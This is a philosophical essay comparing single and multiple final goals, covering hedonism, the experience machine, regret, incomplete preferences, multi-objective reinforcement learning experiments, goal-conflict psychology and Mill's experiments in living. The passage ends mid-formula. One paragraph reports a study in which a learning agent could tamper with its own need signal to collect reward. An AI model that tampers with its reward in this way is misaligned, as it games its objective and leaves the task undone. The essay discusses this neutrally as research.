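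Yudkowsky's test is also limited because it can show what someone cares about but not whether they are right to care about it. A committed hedonist could accept that a universe of blissful brains would be the best outcome and say that people object only because they picture it from the outside.

### Why people have many drives

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, a 2007 LessWrong essay, Yudkowsky explains why evolution would have left people with many basic wants. Natural selection favors genes with high inclusive genetic fitness, meaning genes that cause more copies of themselves to exist, including copies in relatives. But people clearly don't want only to spread their genes, since they use contraception. Yudkowsky thinks an animal with that single want is possible in principle. It wouldn't need hunger, because it could eat knowing that starving animals don't reproduce, and it could stop eating sweets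 once they became harmful.

His explanation is based on the order in which abilities evolved. Animals learned from rewards long before any of them could reason about distant consequences. None could foresee that fruit eaten in autumn would become fat that helped them survive the winter and mate in the spring. But animals that found fruit delicious ate it anyway and left more descendants. Selection therefore built up separate rewards for eating, sex, forming alliances, helping siblings and finding things out.

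When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things their brains already rewarded. That took a fairly small change to the brain. Replacing all the rewards with a single desire for genetic fitness would have meant rebuilding the motivational system and giving the brain knowledge that biologists acquired only in the last century or so. So people want sugar, status, children and the music of Bach, whether or not these help them reproduce.

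This gives a reason to expect many drives and removes one reason to expect a single drive. It doesn't show that the drives are worth having, since selection could favour a taste for revenge as easily as a love of music. Yudkowsky accepts that his preference for a varied future over one full of efficient replicators also came from evolution. He asks "So what?", and he is right that this origin doesn't discredit the preference, though it doesn't support it either.

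A hedonist could argue that the story supports her view. Every drive in it works through reward, so perhaps people's many desires are all routes to pleasure. But reward may explain why a mother cares about her son without being what she wants. If he were drowning, she would refuse a pill that made her feel certain he was safe.

### Whether reflection would simplify values

Wei Dai has questioned whether complicated drives imply complicated values. He considers the view that a person's real values are those she would endorse after thinking everything through. On that view, much of what evolution left in us might turn out to be mere behaviour rather than values. For example, a person with Tourette's syndrome may curse in complicated patterns, but this doesn't mean she values cursing.

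Wei Dai applies the idea to his own boredom. He sometimes wishes he got bored less easily. When he asks himself why he would object to a future in which nobody was ever bored, he finds that he dislikes the thought of things being too easy. He suspects this comes from wanting to look like someone who enjoys a challenge, and he doesn't want to base his values on that. More generally, he thinks a candidate value should be included only if there is a reason to include it, not just because there is no reason to reject it.

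One of his critics replied that simplicity is the claim that needs evidence. Few of the values an agent could have are simple, and a human brain holds a great deal of information. Without a specific reason, we should no more expect that information to reduce to a short principle than we should expect the air in a room to gather in one corner. Yudkowsky gives a similar argument about computer files. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ files of 1,000 bytes but fewer than 2⁷⁹²¹ descriptions of 990 bytes or less, so fewer than one file in 10²³ can be shortened by even 1%.

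Someone else in the discussion answered that some things tend to be simple, including much of mathematics, and that nobody had shown that minds aren't among them. This is a fair reply to the counting argument, which applies only to files picked at random. Pages of English aren't random, and most can be shortened considerably. Human values weren't picked at random either. But the evolutionary account gives a more specific reason for doubt, because it describes drives that selection added separately for different purposes. Anyone who expects reflection to merge these drives into one needs to explain how. Wei Dai's example shows at most how a person might drop one of them.

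People also have to judge their attitudes using the attitudes they already have, so a woman who loves her friends and enjoys new experiences will probably approve of both attitudes. Someone who starts with a strong feeling that morality ought to be simple may discard many of theirs. Two thoughtful people could therefore end up with different values, one with pleasure alone and the other with most of Frankena's list. That would support Wei Dai's claim that some people's values might be simple, but not a claim that everyone's are.

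Even a hedonist would struggle to write a short description of what she values. She would have to decide whether two identical copies of a happy brain contain twice as much pleasure as one, whether a program feels better when it stores a larger number in its reward register, and how to compare worlds that contain infinitely many people. Each answer makes the description longer. Human value could therefore be complex even if hedonism is correct, just as "worthwhile happiness" was a single goal that needed a long explanation.

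### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known objection to hedonism. The machine can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. You will not remember plugging in, and nobody needs you to stay outside, because everyone else can use a machine too. You plug in for two years at a time in Nozick's 1974 version and for life in his 1989 version. If only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad, you should plug in.

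Most people refuse to enter the experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) tested several versions of the scenario, and 84% of participants who read Nozick's 1974 version chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports 71% for a shorter version by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven. These majorities don't prove that hedonism is false, since most people could be wrong about what is good for them. Nozick's argument works better as the claim that the best explanation of why so many people care about reality for its own sake is that it really is good for them. Hedonists have therefore looked for other explanations.

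Matthew Silverstein argues that people prefer reality to the experience machine because pleasure has shaped all their desires, including this one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that his argument assumes people are ultimately motivated only by pleasure, when the experience machine seems to be a counterexample. Even if he is right about where the desire came from, a woman who first loved the violin for the pleasure it gave her may now love playing for its own sake. Ben Bramble, writing in 2016, doubts that a machine could supply the pleasures of love and friendship, given how crude artificial intelligence was then at conversation and facial expressions. But Nozick stipulates that the machine can supply any experience a person wants.

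Ordinary participants ignore the stipulations too. Of those who refused in Weijers's study, 34% gave answers that rejected part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. He classed another 10% of the refusals as overactive imagination, such as finding the machine scary or unnatural. If we discard all these answers and assume that the two groups didn't overlap, 47 refusals remain out of every 63 answers, which is still 75%. (This removes bad reasons from only one side, because some of the people who plugged in may have misread the story as well.)

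A more serious worry is that people may prefer the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the scenario. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's account, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to unplug.

De Brigard put three versions of this question to 72 American undergraduates. 54% chose to unplug when told nothing about their real lives, 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and only 13% when told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison.

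Between 16% and 29% of people in the other studies were willing to enter the machine, but 46% of De Brigard's students would have stayed in it when they knew nothing about the alternative. This suggests that people partly choose whatever is familiar. However, only about 24 students read each version of the scenario, so the true share who would leave, 54% in this sample, could easily be anywhere from 35% to 75%. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) also suggests that people may be avoiding risk, and points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences.

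Basil Smith objected that the reversed scenario is not a mirror image of Nozick's, because De Brigard's students would have had to give up everyone they had ever known. Smith's own experiments suggest that this can make the attachment to the status quo look stronger than it is. Weijers tried to remove the status quo. In his scenario, a stranger learns that he has unknowingly been switching between reality and a machine, spending half his time in each, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Weijers asked participants what would be best for the stranger, ignoring everyone else, and their answers were split almost evenly.

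An even split is much weaker evidence against hedonism than an 84% majority, but it doesn't support hedonism either. Hedonism implies that the stranger should obviously choose the machine, and about half the participants disagreed. Pluralists can explain the prison result by saying that contact with reality is good but freedom and comfort sometimes matter more.

If people stay where they are because of their friends and family, this may weaken Nozick's claim that they care about reality as such, but it doesn't help hedonists, because the machine could supply equally pleasant friendships with other people. A woman who would refuse to swap her friends for equally enjoyable replacements cares about those particular people, which is a final goal other than pleasure.

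Wireheading tests hedonism more directly than the experience machine does. The machine offers the experience of poetry, love and adventure, whereas a wire in the brain's pleasure centre offers only pleasure. Someone who thinks that only experiences matter, but that pleasure isn't the only good thing about them, could accept the machine and refuse the wire. Hedonism implies that the wire is better if it produces more pleasure. The LessWrong poster who rejected wireheading but could find no grounds for doing so may have been looking for a single quantity that the wire fails to maximise. A pluralist doesn't need one, and can object that a person on the wire has no friends, understands nothing and achieves nothing.

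### Regretting the right choice

Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker based another argument for pluralism on regret. Suppose Ruth has one free weekend and can either take her child to the sea or play in a concert. She chooses the sea, which is the better choice. It still seems reasonable for her to regret missing the concert, even if she would choose the same again. If the two options differed only in how much of a single value they offered, her regret would seem as odd as taking a $20 note instead of a $10 note and regretting the ten. Pluralists say her regret makes sense because the concert would have given her something that the sea did not.

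Thomas Hurka has replied that monists can explain regret too, because two things can be good for the same reason and still be distinct goods. For example, a nurse with one dose of painkiller would be right to give it to the patient in worse pain. She could still reasonably regret that the other patient was suffering, even if she thought pain was the only thing that mattered.

The nurse's case shows that regret can be reasonable even when only one value is at stake. Ruth's regret is harder for a hedonist to explain. The nurse can regret that the second patient goes without relief, but Ruth herself gets more pleasure at the sea than she would have had at the concert. If pleasure were all that mattered in her life, it is unclear why she should mind which pleasures she had. A hedonist could reply that her regret is natural but unreasonable.

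Moore's kind of monism does better, because it allows music and family life to be different goods. But it still implies that the same thing makes both valuable. Chang, quoted in *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism*, finds it hard to believe that this is all that makes them valuable.

### Choosing without one scale

Pluralists still have to answer Sidgwick's question of how to choose between truth and happiness. One answer is that a person can compare two goods without reducing them to a third. The function xy, with x for the cello and y for history, ranks every possible division of Ruth's hours on a single scale, although the two goals remain separate values and neither is a means to the other. Rawls points out, though, that such a function gives her no method for arriving at a ranking.

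A person may not always be able to rank her options. Rawls describes someone deciding between a holiday in Paris and one in Rome. On reflection, she may find that she mainly wants to study certain styles of art, and that Paris is better for all of them. But if she wants to see both the most famous museum, in Paris, and the most famous church in Christendom, in Rome, she may be unable to choose. To test whether she is merely indifferent, we could add a free lunch to the trip to Rome. If she were indifferent, the lunch would decide the matter. If she still can't choose, she has no ranking of the two trips, and her preferences are incomplete.

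No single utility function can represent these preferences. It would have to give Paris the same number as Rome and also the same number as Rome with lunch, although she prefers Rome with lunch to Rome without it. A set of functions can do better. Suppose Ruth values x hours of cello and y hours of history at

wx + (1 − w)y,

but has no settled weight w, only a range from 0.4 to 0.6. She prefers one week to another only if it scores higher for every weight in the range.

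| Week | Score if w = 0.4 | Score if w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cello week: 6 hours of cello, 4 of history | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| History week: 4 hours of cello, 6 of history | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Longer cello week: 6.1 hours of cello, 4 of history | 4.84 | 5.26 |

The longer cello week is better than the ordinary one for every weight, but whether either is better than the history week depends on the weight.

It seems someone could exploit this. Suppose Ruth has the longer cello week and a trader offers to swap it for the history week. She has no preference between them, so she might accept. He then offers her the ordinary cello week for the history week, and she might accept that too. She would have lost six minutes of cello and gained nothing, and the trader could keep going with slightly worse offers.

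But Ruth doesn't have to accept both exchanges. The car buyer with circular preferences wanted each exchange that left her worse off, whereas Ruth has no preference for either of hers. She can protect herself by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already given up. Under this rule she may take the history week, but she will then refuse the ordinary cello week because she gave up a longer one. She has to remember her past choices, and once she has the history week she behaves as if she preferred it to the ordinary cello week. A critic might say she has therefore completed her preferences. If so, she did it by choosing, not by discovering how much of some common value each week contained.

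Rawls accepts this. If someone chooses a plan of life after careful deliberation, carries it out and finds it worthwhile, he sees no grounds for saying that she would have done better with another. *Monism and Pluralism about Value* (2015), however, mentions a worry that some forms of pluralism imply that no choice would be justified in certain situations. Ruth could avoid all such conflicts by taking the pill that leaves her wanting only the cello. But this would be a poor reason to take it, because she would give up her child and her book as final goals to avoid some hard decisions about them.

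## What an agent gains and loses by having several goals

Having five final goals has drawbacks for Ruth, including hard decisions. Many pleasures come only to people who want something other than pleasure, so she might miss them if she followed a hedonist's advice to avoid these decisions by aiming at pleasure and treating everything else as a means to it. Sidgwick acknowledged this difficulty, which philosophers call the paradox of hedonism.

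### How aiming at pleasure can miss it

Someone who cares about things other than pleasure can end up with more pleasure than someone who seeks only pleasure. Suppose Ruth visits an old friend every Sunday. She cares about him, and an ordinary visit gives her 10 units of pleasure. A woman who sought only pleasure would get 2 from a visit, because most of the enjoyment comes from being glad to see him. She therefore stays at home and watches television, which gives her 4. For six weeks of the year the friend is in hospital, and Ruth still visits, though each visit is miserable and gives her −5. Over the year Ruth gets 430 units of pleasure (46 × 10 − 6 × 5), and the other woman gets 208 (52 × 4).

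The pleasure-seeker would get 484 units, more than Ruth, by visiting in the good weeks and watching television in the bad ones, but only if she enjoyed the good weeks as much as Ruth does. Someone who is ready to drop a friend when he becomes dull company doesn't care about him in the way this enjoyment requires. To get the pleasure, she has to want his company and his welfare for their own sake, even in weeks when they bring her none.

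In *Rationality within Reason*, Schmidtz (1992) argues that people don't become happy by pursuing things they would otherwise see no point in pursuing. If Ruth didn't care whether her history of the village was any good, she would have little to be happy about when she finished it. Schmidtz concludes that happiness may be a standard for judging a whole life but cannot be the goal of a life.

The paradox applies only to pleasures that depend on caring about something other than pleasure. Ruth can enjoy a hot bath even if she runs it purely for enjoyment. A wire in her brain's pleasure centre would give her pleasure even if she cared about nothing else. An agent that could get all its pleasure from such a wire would therefore not need friends.

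The paradox also doesn't favour many goals over few. Nora can be delighted when she finishes her marathon because she wants to finish it for its own sake, and that is a single goal. For people as they are, the paradox rules out caring only about their own pleasure from day to day, which is just one particular narrow goal.

### Choosing a goal for one reason and pursuing it for another

Schmidtz (2008) argues in *Choosing Ends* that a person's reason for choosing a goal can differ from her later reason for pursuing it. If a hedonist takes up friendship because it will make her happy, friendship need not remain a means to happiness.

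Schmidtz gives the example of Kate, a teenager who wants to settle on a career but has no idea what to do with her life. She decides to become a surgeon, and in time she comes to care about surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her teenage goal a "maieutic" end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by acquiring other ends. If Kate had become a surgeon only for the prestige, she would have lost her reason to operate when she stopped caring about prestige. But she still has reason to operate after she stops pursuing the goal of settling on a career, because she now cares about surgery itself.

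A critic could insist that Kate still practises medicine only to have a career. Schmidtz accepts that some people are like this, but he thinks whether someone is like this is a question about psychology that definitions cannot settle. He suggests he may have developed his own love of writing partly because it would help him get a job at a research university, but it doesn't follow that he will stop wanting to write when he retires.

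The same process could lead from one final goal to a rich set. A woman who wants only to stay alive has reason to find other things to care about, because, Schmidtz argues, the will to live weakens in people who have nothing to live for. Once she loves a child and a profession, she needs to stay alive for their sake too. Every goal in the set now has a justification, including the survival she started with. A desire for happiness or a dislike of boredom could start the process just as well. Schmidtz also suggests that organisms with no instinct except to replicate would be bad at replicating, which is close to Yudkowsky's account of why evolution gave people many drives.

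This is a good reply to the charge that rich goals are irrational, because it shows how a narrow goal could itself give an agent reason to acquire others. However, it relies on facts about human beings. A creature whose will to live never weakened would gain nothing by finding more to live for. And one absorbing goal might be enough for a person, as the marathon seems to be for Nora.

One reason to have several goals is that any of them can become impossible. If each goal independently has a 20% chance of becoming impossible, Nora has a 20% chance of being left with nothing to pursue, while Ruth has about a 0.03% chance (0.2⁵) of losing all five of her goals. In practice, Ruth's risks are not independent, since a serious illness could end several of her projects at once. She is also more likely than Nora to lose at least one goal (67% if the risks were independent), and her other goals wouldn't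 fully compensate for the loss. Schmidtz says that happiness at home cannot make up for a ruined career, because different sources of happiness are not interchangeable.

### The dispute over a single reward

Researchers also use computer experiments to study what several goals do for an agent. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to get more of a numerical reward. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed in 2021 that maximising a scalar reward, a single number at each moment, is enough to account for all intelligence, natural and artificial. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that intelligent agents need a vector reward, with a separate number for each objective.

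Part of their case concerns weighted sums. Suppose a week can give Ruth 10 units of cello and none of history, 10 of history and none of cello, or 4 of each. If cello has weight w and history has weight 1 − w, the three weeks score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the mixed week. But if Ruth's utility is cello multiplied by history, the mixed week wins by 16 to 0. That product is also a single number, so the example counts against weighted sums and not against scalar rewards in general. (A learner that adds up its rewards step by step would have to receive this one at the end of the week.)

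Vamplew and colleagues also say that no scalar can represent some preferences, such as those of a driver who always puts safety first and considers speed only to break ties. This is true if safety and speed vary continuously, and such a driver violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. But if safety comes in whole levels and speed runs from 0 to 10, the formula 11 × safety + speed ranks every option correctly.

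Their argument about changing goals is more persuasive. A learner that receives only a total has no record of how much each objective contributed, so it has to learn again from experience if the weights change. A learner with separate records can apply the new weights to what it already knows. But this advantage comes from how an agent stores what it has learned, so an agent with one final goal could also benefit whenever it had to change its methods.

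Vamplew and colleagues cite animals' separate drives as evidence for their view, and point out that even salt intake depends on several signals. They argue that an animal's needs could not be combined into one reward because they operate on different timescales. Pain calls for an immediate response, whereas hunger can wait for hours or days. This conclusion doesn't follow, because a single formula can give each need more weight as it becomes more urgent.

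### A separate learner for each bodily need

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested a formula of this kind against separate rewards in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. Their simulated agent moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place, and could see only its immediate surroundings. For each resource, the agent had an internal level that started at 0.5, had a target of 5 and fell by 0.004 with every step. If the agent stayed beside one resource, the other three levels would run down. It had 30,000 steps to learn to keep all four near the target.

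One version of the agent had a single neural network with a reward that combined all four needs. The other had four smaller networks, each with a reward that depended on one need. Each of these networks estimated how good every move would be for its need, and the agent usually took the move with the highest total. Both versions had about 1.09 million parameters, and the researchers chose the settings that worked best for the single network.

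Learners of this type usually begin with a period of mostly random moves, so that they don't settle too soon on a poor strategy. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this period from 1 step to 10,000. The single network did better with longer periods. The four networks needed almost no random moves and, with a period of 1 step, performed at least as well as the best single networks. The researchers propose that each network benefits from exploration caused by the others. When the agent heads for food, the network that learns about water gets information from places that its own estimates would not have led the agent to visit.

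In another test, halfway through training, the researchers fixed one level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered. Across 50 runs, the agent with four networks kept its other three levels steady, while the agent with one network lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

Some of this difference may come from the reward formulas. The single network's reward was the reduction in √(Σd⁴), where d is each need's distance from its target, while each separate network's reward was the reduction in its own d². The table shows the rewards for two improvements when the agent is 4 units short of food and 1 unit short of water.

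| Improvement | Combined reward | Reward to the network for that need |
|---|---|---|
| Food shortage falls from 4 to 3 | 6.98 | 7 |
| Water shortage falls from 1 to 0 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Food shortage falls from 4 to 3 while another level is stuck at 20 | 0.39 | 7 |

The combined formula gives almost no weight to a small need when a larger one is present. If the level stuck at 20 stays in the formula, that level also removes most of the reward for attending to anything else. The experiment therefore changed both the formula and the number of networks. Testing a single network with a reward based on the sum of the squares would have shown how much the division into four contributed by itself.

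A follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), used a wider range of simulations. Agents with a separate learner for each need again explored without being told to, coped better with changing environments, and still met their needs well as the number of needs grew. The study attributes these benefits to exploration and to more efficient representation, since each learner can concentrate on what matters for one need. A single learner can also work. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), one learner managed a problem with two resources, and the single network of 2022 reliably reached its targets before anyone disturbed it.

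The 2022 experiment compared two ways of pursuing the same four goals, so it can't show whether an agent is better off with four goals or with one. An agent that needed only food could have found the food and stayed there.

### Several objectives and one score

A later experiment comes closer to the question, because it scored agents with several objectives on the reward that a single-objective agent is trained to maximise. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in environments that kept changing, such as a one-legged robot hopping over floors with different amounts of grip. The usual reward for this robot adds 1.5 times its forward speed to a bonus for not falling and a small term for effort. A single-objective agent learns one policy, or way of behaving, that maximises this total. The multi-objective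 methods treat the parts as separate objectives, and may add others such as torso height. They learn many policies, each suited to a different balance between the objectives.

Teoh and colleagues then scored these policies by the single-objective agent's own reward. In six test environments, several multi-objective methods beat that agent by large margins. In the other simulated tasks, the leading multi-objective methods beat or roughly matched it.

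The robot's behaviour suggests why. In the default environment, the most successful policy put more weight on speed and leaned forward. On a slippery floor, leaning forward was dangerous, and the most successful policy balanced speed against keeping the torso high. The usual reward has no term for torso height, so the robot scored better by pursuing something that did not count towards its score. This resembles the paradox of hedonism, although here the researchers used the score to select the useful extra objective.

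But the scoring method favoured agents with many policies. For each environment, Teoh and colleagues took the best result among the policies they sampled. They also took the single-objective agent's best result from an equal number of attempts, but all its attempts used the same way of moving. Suppose leaning scores 100 on a dry floor and 20 on a slippery one, while staying upright scores 60 on both. If the two floors are equally common, either policy averages 60. An agent that has both and always picks the right one averages 80. Getting that benefit in practice requires a way to identify the floor, but Teoh and colleagues found the best policy only by trying all the ones they had sampled.

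Multi-objective methods also fell well short of the best achievable results in the changing environments. Teoh and colleagues measured how much of the best achievable range of trade-offs each method covered, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best method scored 0.66 in a simple spacecraft-landing task, 0.56 with the hopping robot, 0.41 with a simulated humanoid and 0.07 in Super Mario Bros. When they left one stage of that game out of training, performance on that stage was negligible.

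### Why separate signals are not separate final goals

Someone who cared only about how far the robot travels would have good reason to train it with several objectives. Torso height, for example, would matter to them only as a means to distance. Likewise, a runner with one final goal can learn more by tracking her sleep, diet and pace separately than from her finishing times alone. These experiments are evidence for having many instrumental goals, or for learning from separate signals, and an agent with a single final goal can do either.

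The extra objectives may not be necessary. In *Cooperative and Competitive Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, several different learners worked on the same task. A complex learner improved faster with the help of a simple one that could not itself reach the best performance. Since all the learners had the same goal, the benefit came from differences between them. Such differences might also explain part of the advantage of Dulberg's four networks.

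An argument for having many final goals has to show that wanting something for its own sake achieves more than wanting it as a means. The paradox of hedonism shows this for some pleasures. Curiosity may be another case, because someone who enjoys finding things out may make discoveries whose use she could not have foreseen, which a person who investigates only what looks useful will miss. Peterson and Verstynen (2021), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, argue that animals should explore for the sake of learning and not to increase reward. They prove that the simple rule of being curious when information is worth more than reward, and otherwise seeking reward, then gives optimal solutions. The proof concerns an agent that already values learning for its own sake, so it doesn't by itself give an agent that cares only about reward a reason to become curious.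 Such an agent might still have a reason if curiosity brought it more reward in the long run.

An added goal can also interfere with the original one. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes a learner with bounded "needs", including a need to explore that it could satisfy by reaching a view it had not yet seen in that attempt. The learner could also tamper with a need signal. The total reward available from the signal was limited, so the best strategy was to tamper once or twice and then solve the task, but a standard training method failed to learn the task. In an older experiment that the study discusses, an agent rewarded for curiosity learned much more slowly when it could change the channel on a noisy television. A learner may therefore never find the best way to balance two goals, even when that balance would serve both well.

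### Conflict between goals and well-being

When a person has several goals, one can interfere with another. The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of goals, because any two goals may compete. Nora has only one goal, so she has no pairs that could conflict. Ruth's five goals form 10 pairs, and fifteen goals would form 105. If one pair in ten conflicted, Ruth would have one conflict and someone with fifteen goals would have about ten.

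Pursuing one goal can also advance another. If Ruth travelled to the Himalayas with her brother, the trip might serve two of her goals. Having more goals therefore creates more opportunities for conflict, but it doesn't determine how much conflict there will be.

Gorges and Grund (2017), in *Aiming at a Moving Target*, reviewed 30 years of psychological research on conflict between goals and found it surprisingly scattered, with different methods and different terms for the same things. Kelly, Mansell and Wood (2015), in *Goal conflict and well-being*, looked at conflict between goals, ambivalence (mixed feelings about a single goal) and self-discrepancy (the gap between how people see themselves and how they would like to be). They concluded that all three impede well-being, but the evidence was weakest for conflict between goals.

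Ambivalence and self-discrepancy, the two problems for which the evidence of harm is stronger, don't require several goals. Nora, unlike Ruth, has only one final goal, but she could still dread the marathon she longs to finish, or feel that she falls far short of the runner she wants to be.

It is also unclear whether goal conflict makes people unhappy or unhappy people notice more conflict. The University of Exeter's *Goal conflict linked to psychological distress* describes a survey of more than 200 young adults in which goal conflict and ambivalence were each associated with more symptoms of anxiety and depression. Neither predicted worsening symptoms over the following month. This result doesn't support the idea that conflict was making these people worse, though a month may be too short for any harm to appear.

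*Does Goal Conflict Necessarily Undermine Wellbeing?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) found almost no direct relationship between goal conflict and satisfaction with life, with a standardised coefficient of −0.01, where 0 means no relationship. It also found an indirect influence in an analysis that focused on mixed emotions, such as feeling glad and guilty about the same evening. This would fit the view that conflict is unpleasant mainly for people who feel torn by it.

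None of these results shows what would happen if people had fewer final goals. In *Conflict among personal strivings* (1988), for example, 88 undergraduates each listed 15 things they were striving for and rated how much these conflicted. Because everyone listed the same number, the study could compare people by how much their goals conflicted but not by how many they had. A list of strivings also mixes final goals with instrumental ones. A student who wants good marks, a part-time job and more sleep may want all three as means to the same final goal, even though they conflict.

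### Divided effort and slower choices

Time spent on one goal often leaves less for another, and slower progress may make people less happy. *Linking Goal Progress and Subjective Well-Being*, a meta-analysis of 85 studies with 108 separate samples, found a correlation of 0.43 between success in pursuing goals and well-being, so differences in success statistically account for about 18% of the variation in well-being. A person who divided their time among so many projects that none moved forward could lose much of whatever benefit progress brings.

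Success may not cause all of this well-being, since cheerful people may also get more done. The correlation was larger when researchers measured progress towards a goal than when they measured whether people had attained it. This is a slight reason not to choose goals because they are quick to complete, since someone who achieves her only goal in a week can make no further progress until she finds another.

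Having several goals might help people who run into difficulty with one, because they can turn to another. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* combines studies of how people adjust their goals when striving becomes difficult. Flexibility in striving correlated at 0.36 with life satisfaction, across 17 samples and more than 31,000 people, and at 0.38 with a sense of purpose. But a flexible person may have only one final goal and many ways of pursuing it, so this is at best indirect evidence that having several goals helps.

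Choosing also takes longer when more things matter, and that time is taken from the agent's other goals. Suppose Ruth is looking for a house, and another weekend of viewings has a 20% chance of finding one that is better by 5 units. The expected gain is 1 unit, so she should keep looking only if she would lose less than that by giving up the weekend. If she cared about nothing except the house, she might lose almost nothing. Because she also wants to see her child and practise the cello, she may well lose more than 1 unit, and she should stop sooner.

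Schmidtz points out that people seldom know such numbers, and that finding them out can take more effort than it saves. Calculating when to stop comparing brands of toothpaste, for example, isn't worth an afternoon. A common solution is to "satisfice", which means taking the first option that is good enough. A person can do this in many parts of her life so that her life as a whole goes better.

Satisficing doesn't make it rational to settle for less without a reason. The philosopher Michael Slote argued that a man selling his house may rationally choose a satisfactory offer over a better one, but Schmidtz disagrees. If the man has offers of $200,000 and $210,000 and prefers the larger, he can't justify taking the smaller by saying that it is satisfactory, because both offers are. But he might sensibly accept $200,000 before the second offer arrives, since waiting is risky and takes up his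 attention.

Moderation is different from satisficing because it concerns how much a person wants, not how she looks for it. Someone determined to be a millionaire by the age of thirty may stop once he has his million, but his goal was hardly moderate. Slote's example of moderation is a woman who wants to be a really fine lawyer like her mother, but not the best lawyer she could possibly be. Schmidtz thinks her ambition can be rational for several reasons:

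- She may want time for her children and her health, and find it easier to stop working if she is content with a good career.
- Her mother's example gives her something definite to aim at, whereas "the best possible lawyer" may give her no idea where to start.
- She may become a better lawyer by copying her mother than by failing to match her mother's most brilliant partner.
- She may simply prefer a moderate life, perhaps because it leaves her more time to think.

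The first of these reasons is the most relevant to a rich set of goals. By wanting less career success, the lawyer makes room for other final goals. Advice to moderate one's desires can therefore mean wanting a limited amount of many things, which is nearly the opposite of wanting only one.

Some conflicts between goals remain no matter how moderate a person is. Schmidtz opens his 1992 paper with a man who must choose between fighting for a cause he believes in and staying with a family that needs him. Neither goal is a means to the other, and there may be no best choice for his life as a whole. Schmidtz compares this to philosopher John Pollock's example of an immortal who owns a bottle of wine that improves so fast that waiting one more day is always better. No day is the best one to drink it, but picking any day is better than never drinking it. The man should likewise pick one goal if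 he finds no better way to decide, and his regret may fade as he grows into the life he has chosen.

Schmidtz asks why anyone would take on goals that can lead to such choices. He answers that ideals, spouses and children fully enrich a person's life only when she values them for far more than what they do for her. Goals valued this way tend to be hard to measure against one another. He grants that a life without regrets would be preferable, all else equal, but thinks it is not worth it if it means having no goals that could conflict so deeply.

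The man in his example would have to give up his cause or his family. Nora never wanted either, so by her own standards she does not lose anything by going without them. Schmidtz's account of rational choice does not settle whether she is missing something.

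## What a society gains and loses when its members' values differ

A group can have a rich set of goals even when some of its members have narrow ones. If Nora, who only wants to run, lives in the same village as Ruth, the village has a runner, a cellist and a historian. Nora may benefit from neighbours who want different things, even if she would gain nothing by wanting them herself.

### Mill's experiments in living

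John Stuart Mill made the best-known argument for letting people live differently in *On Liberty* (1859). He argues that society should leave people free to try different "experiments of living" as long as they don't harm others. Most of his premises don't require people to have different final goals.

Mill argues that because people make mistakes, and most of their truths are half-truths, different opinions are useful until people get much better at seeing all sides of a question. He thinks different ways of living are useful for the same reason, since a custom may come from too little experience or from a misreading of it. But these mistakes may only be about how to reach a shared goal. Fallibility is a reason for different final goals only if people can also be wrong about what is worth wanting for its own sake.

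Mill adds that people should find out what a way of life is worth by living it. He concedes that few people's experiments would improve on established practice, but unoriginal people can't see in advance what use an original idea will be. Living differently is a good way to test methods. If two families both want happy children, and one is strict and the other lenient, they can compare the results. How living differently could test a final goal is harder to see. Suppose a monk devotes his life to prayer and a dancer hers to dance, and both are satisfied. To say whose experiment went better, we need a standard such as happiness, and then we are judging prayer and dance as means to it. Still, someone who takes up dancing to keep fit may find that she loves it for itself, which she might never have learned from a description.

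People also differ in what suits them. Mill points out that a man can't get boots that fit unless someone makes them to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and he thinks it is no easier to fit someone with a life. A way of living that stimulates one person may crush another. This is a strong reason for variety in how people live, but it doesn't require them to value different things. A hedonist could agree that people need very different lives and still hold that they all need them for pleasure.

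Finally, Mill thinks individuality is itself part of well-being. People exercise judgement, foresight and self-control only when they make choices, and these abilities grow only with use. Someone who follows a custom merely because it is the custom gets no practice, even if it suits him. This is a reason for people to choose their own lives, but not necessarily different ones. If every villager thought hard and independently decided to farm, they would all have exercised these abilities. Mill would expect this to be rare because people's natures differ so much.

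Mill's historical evidence is weak. He credits Europe's progress entirely to the variety of paths its people took, and claims that China had stood still for thousands of years because its people were alike. But printing, gunpowder and the magnetic compass came from China during those years. The two regions also differed in so many other ways that comparing them could not isolate the effect of diversity.

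### Dividing up a search

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher works out mathematically when a group should run different experiments. He imagines chemists who all want to discover the structure of a molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or guess at the structure and build models, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising. But if every chemist uses X-rays, the group will fail if only model-building would have worked.

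In one version, the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it is

p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is the chance of success with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly the method responds to additional ones. Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so the group's chance of success is the sum of the two chances. If there are N chemists, the best number to assign to the better method is

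n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k.

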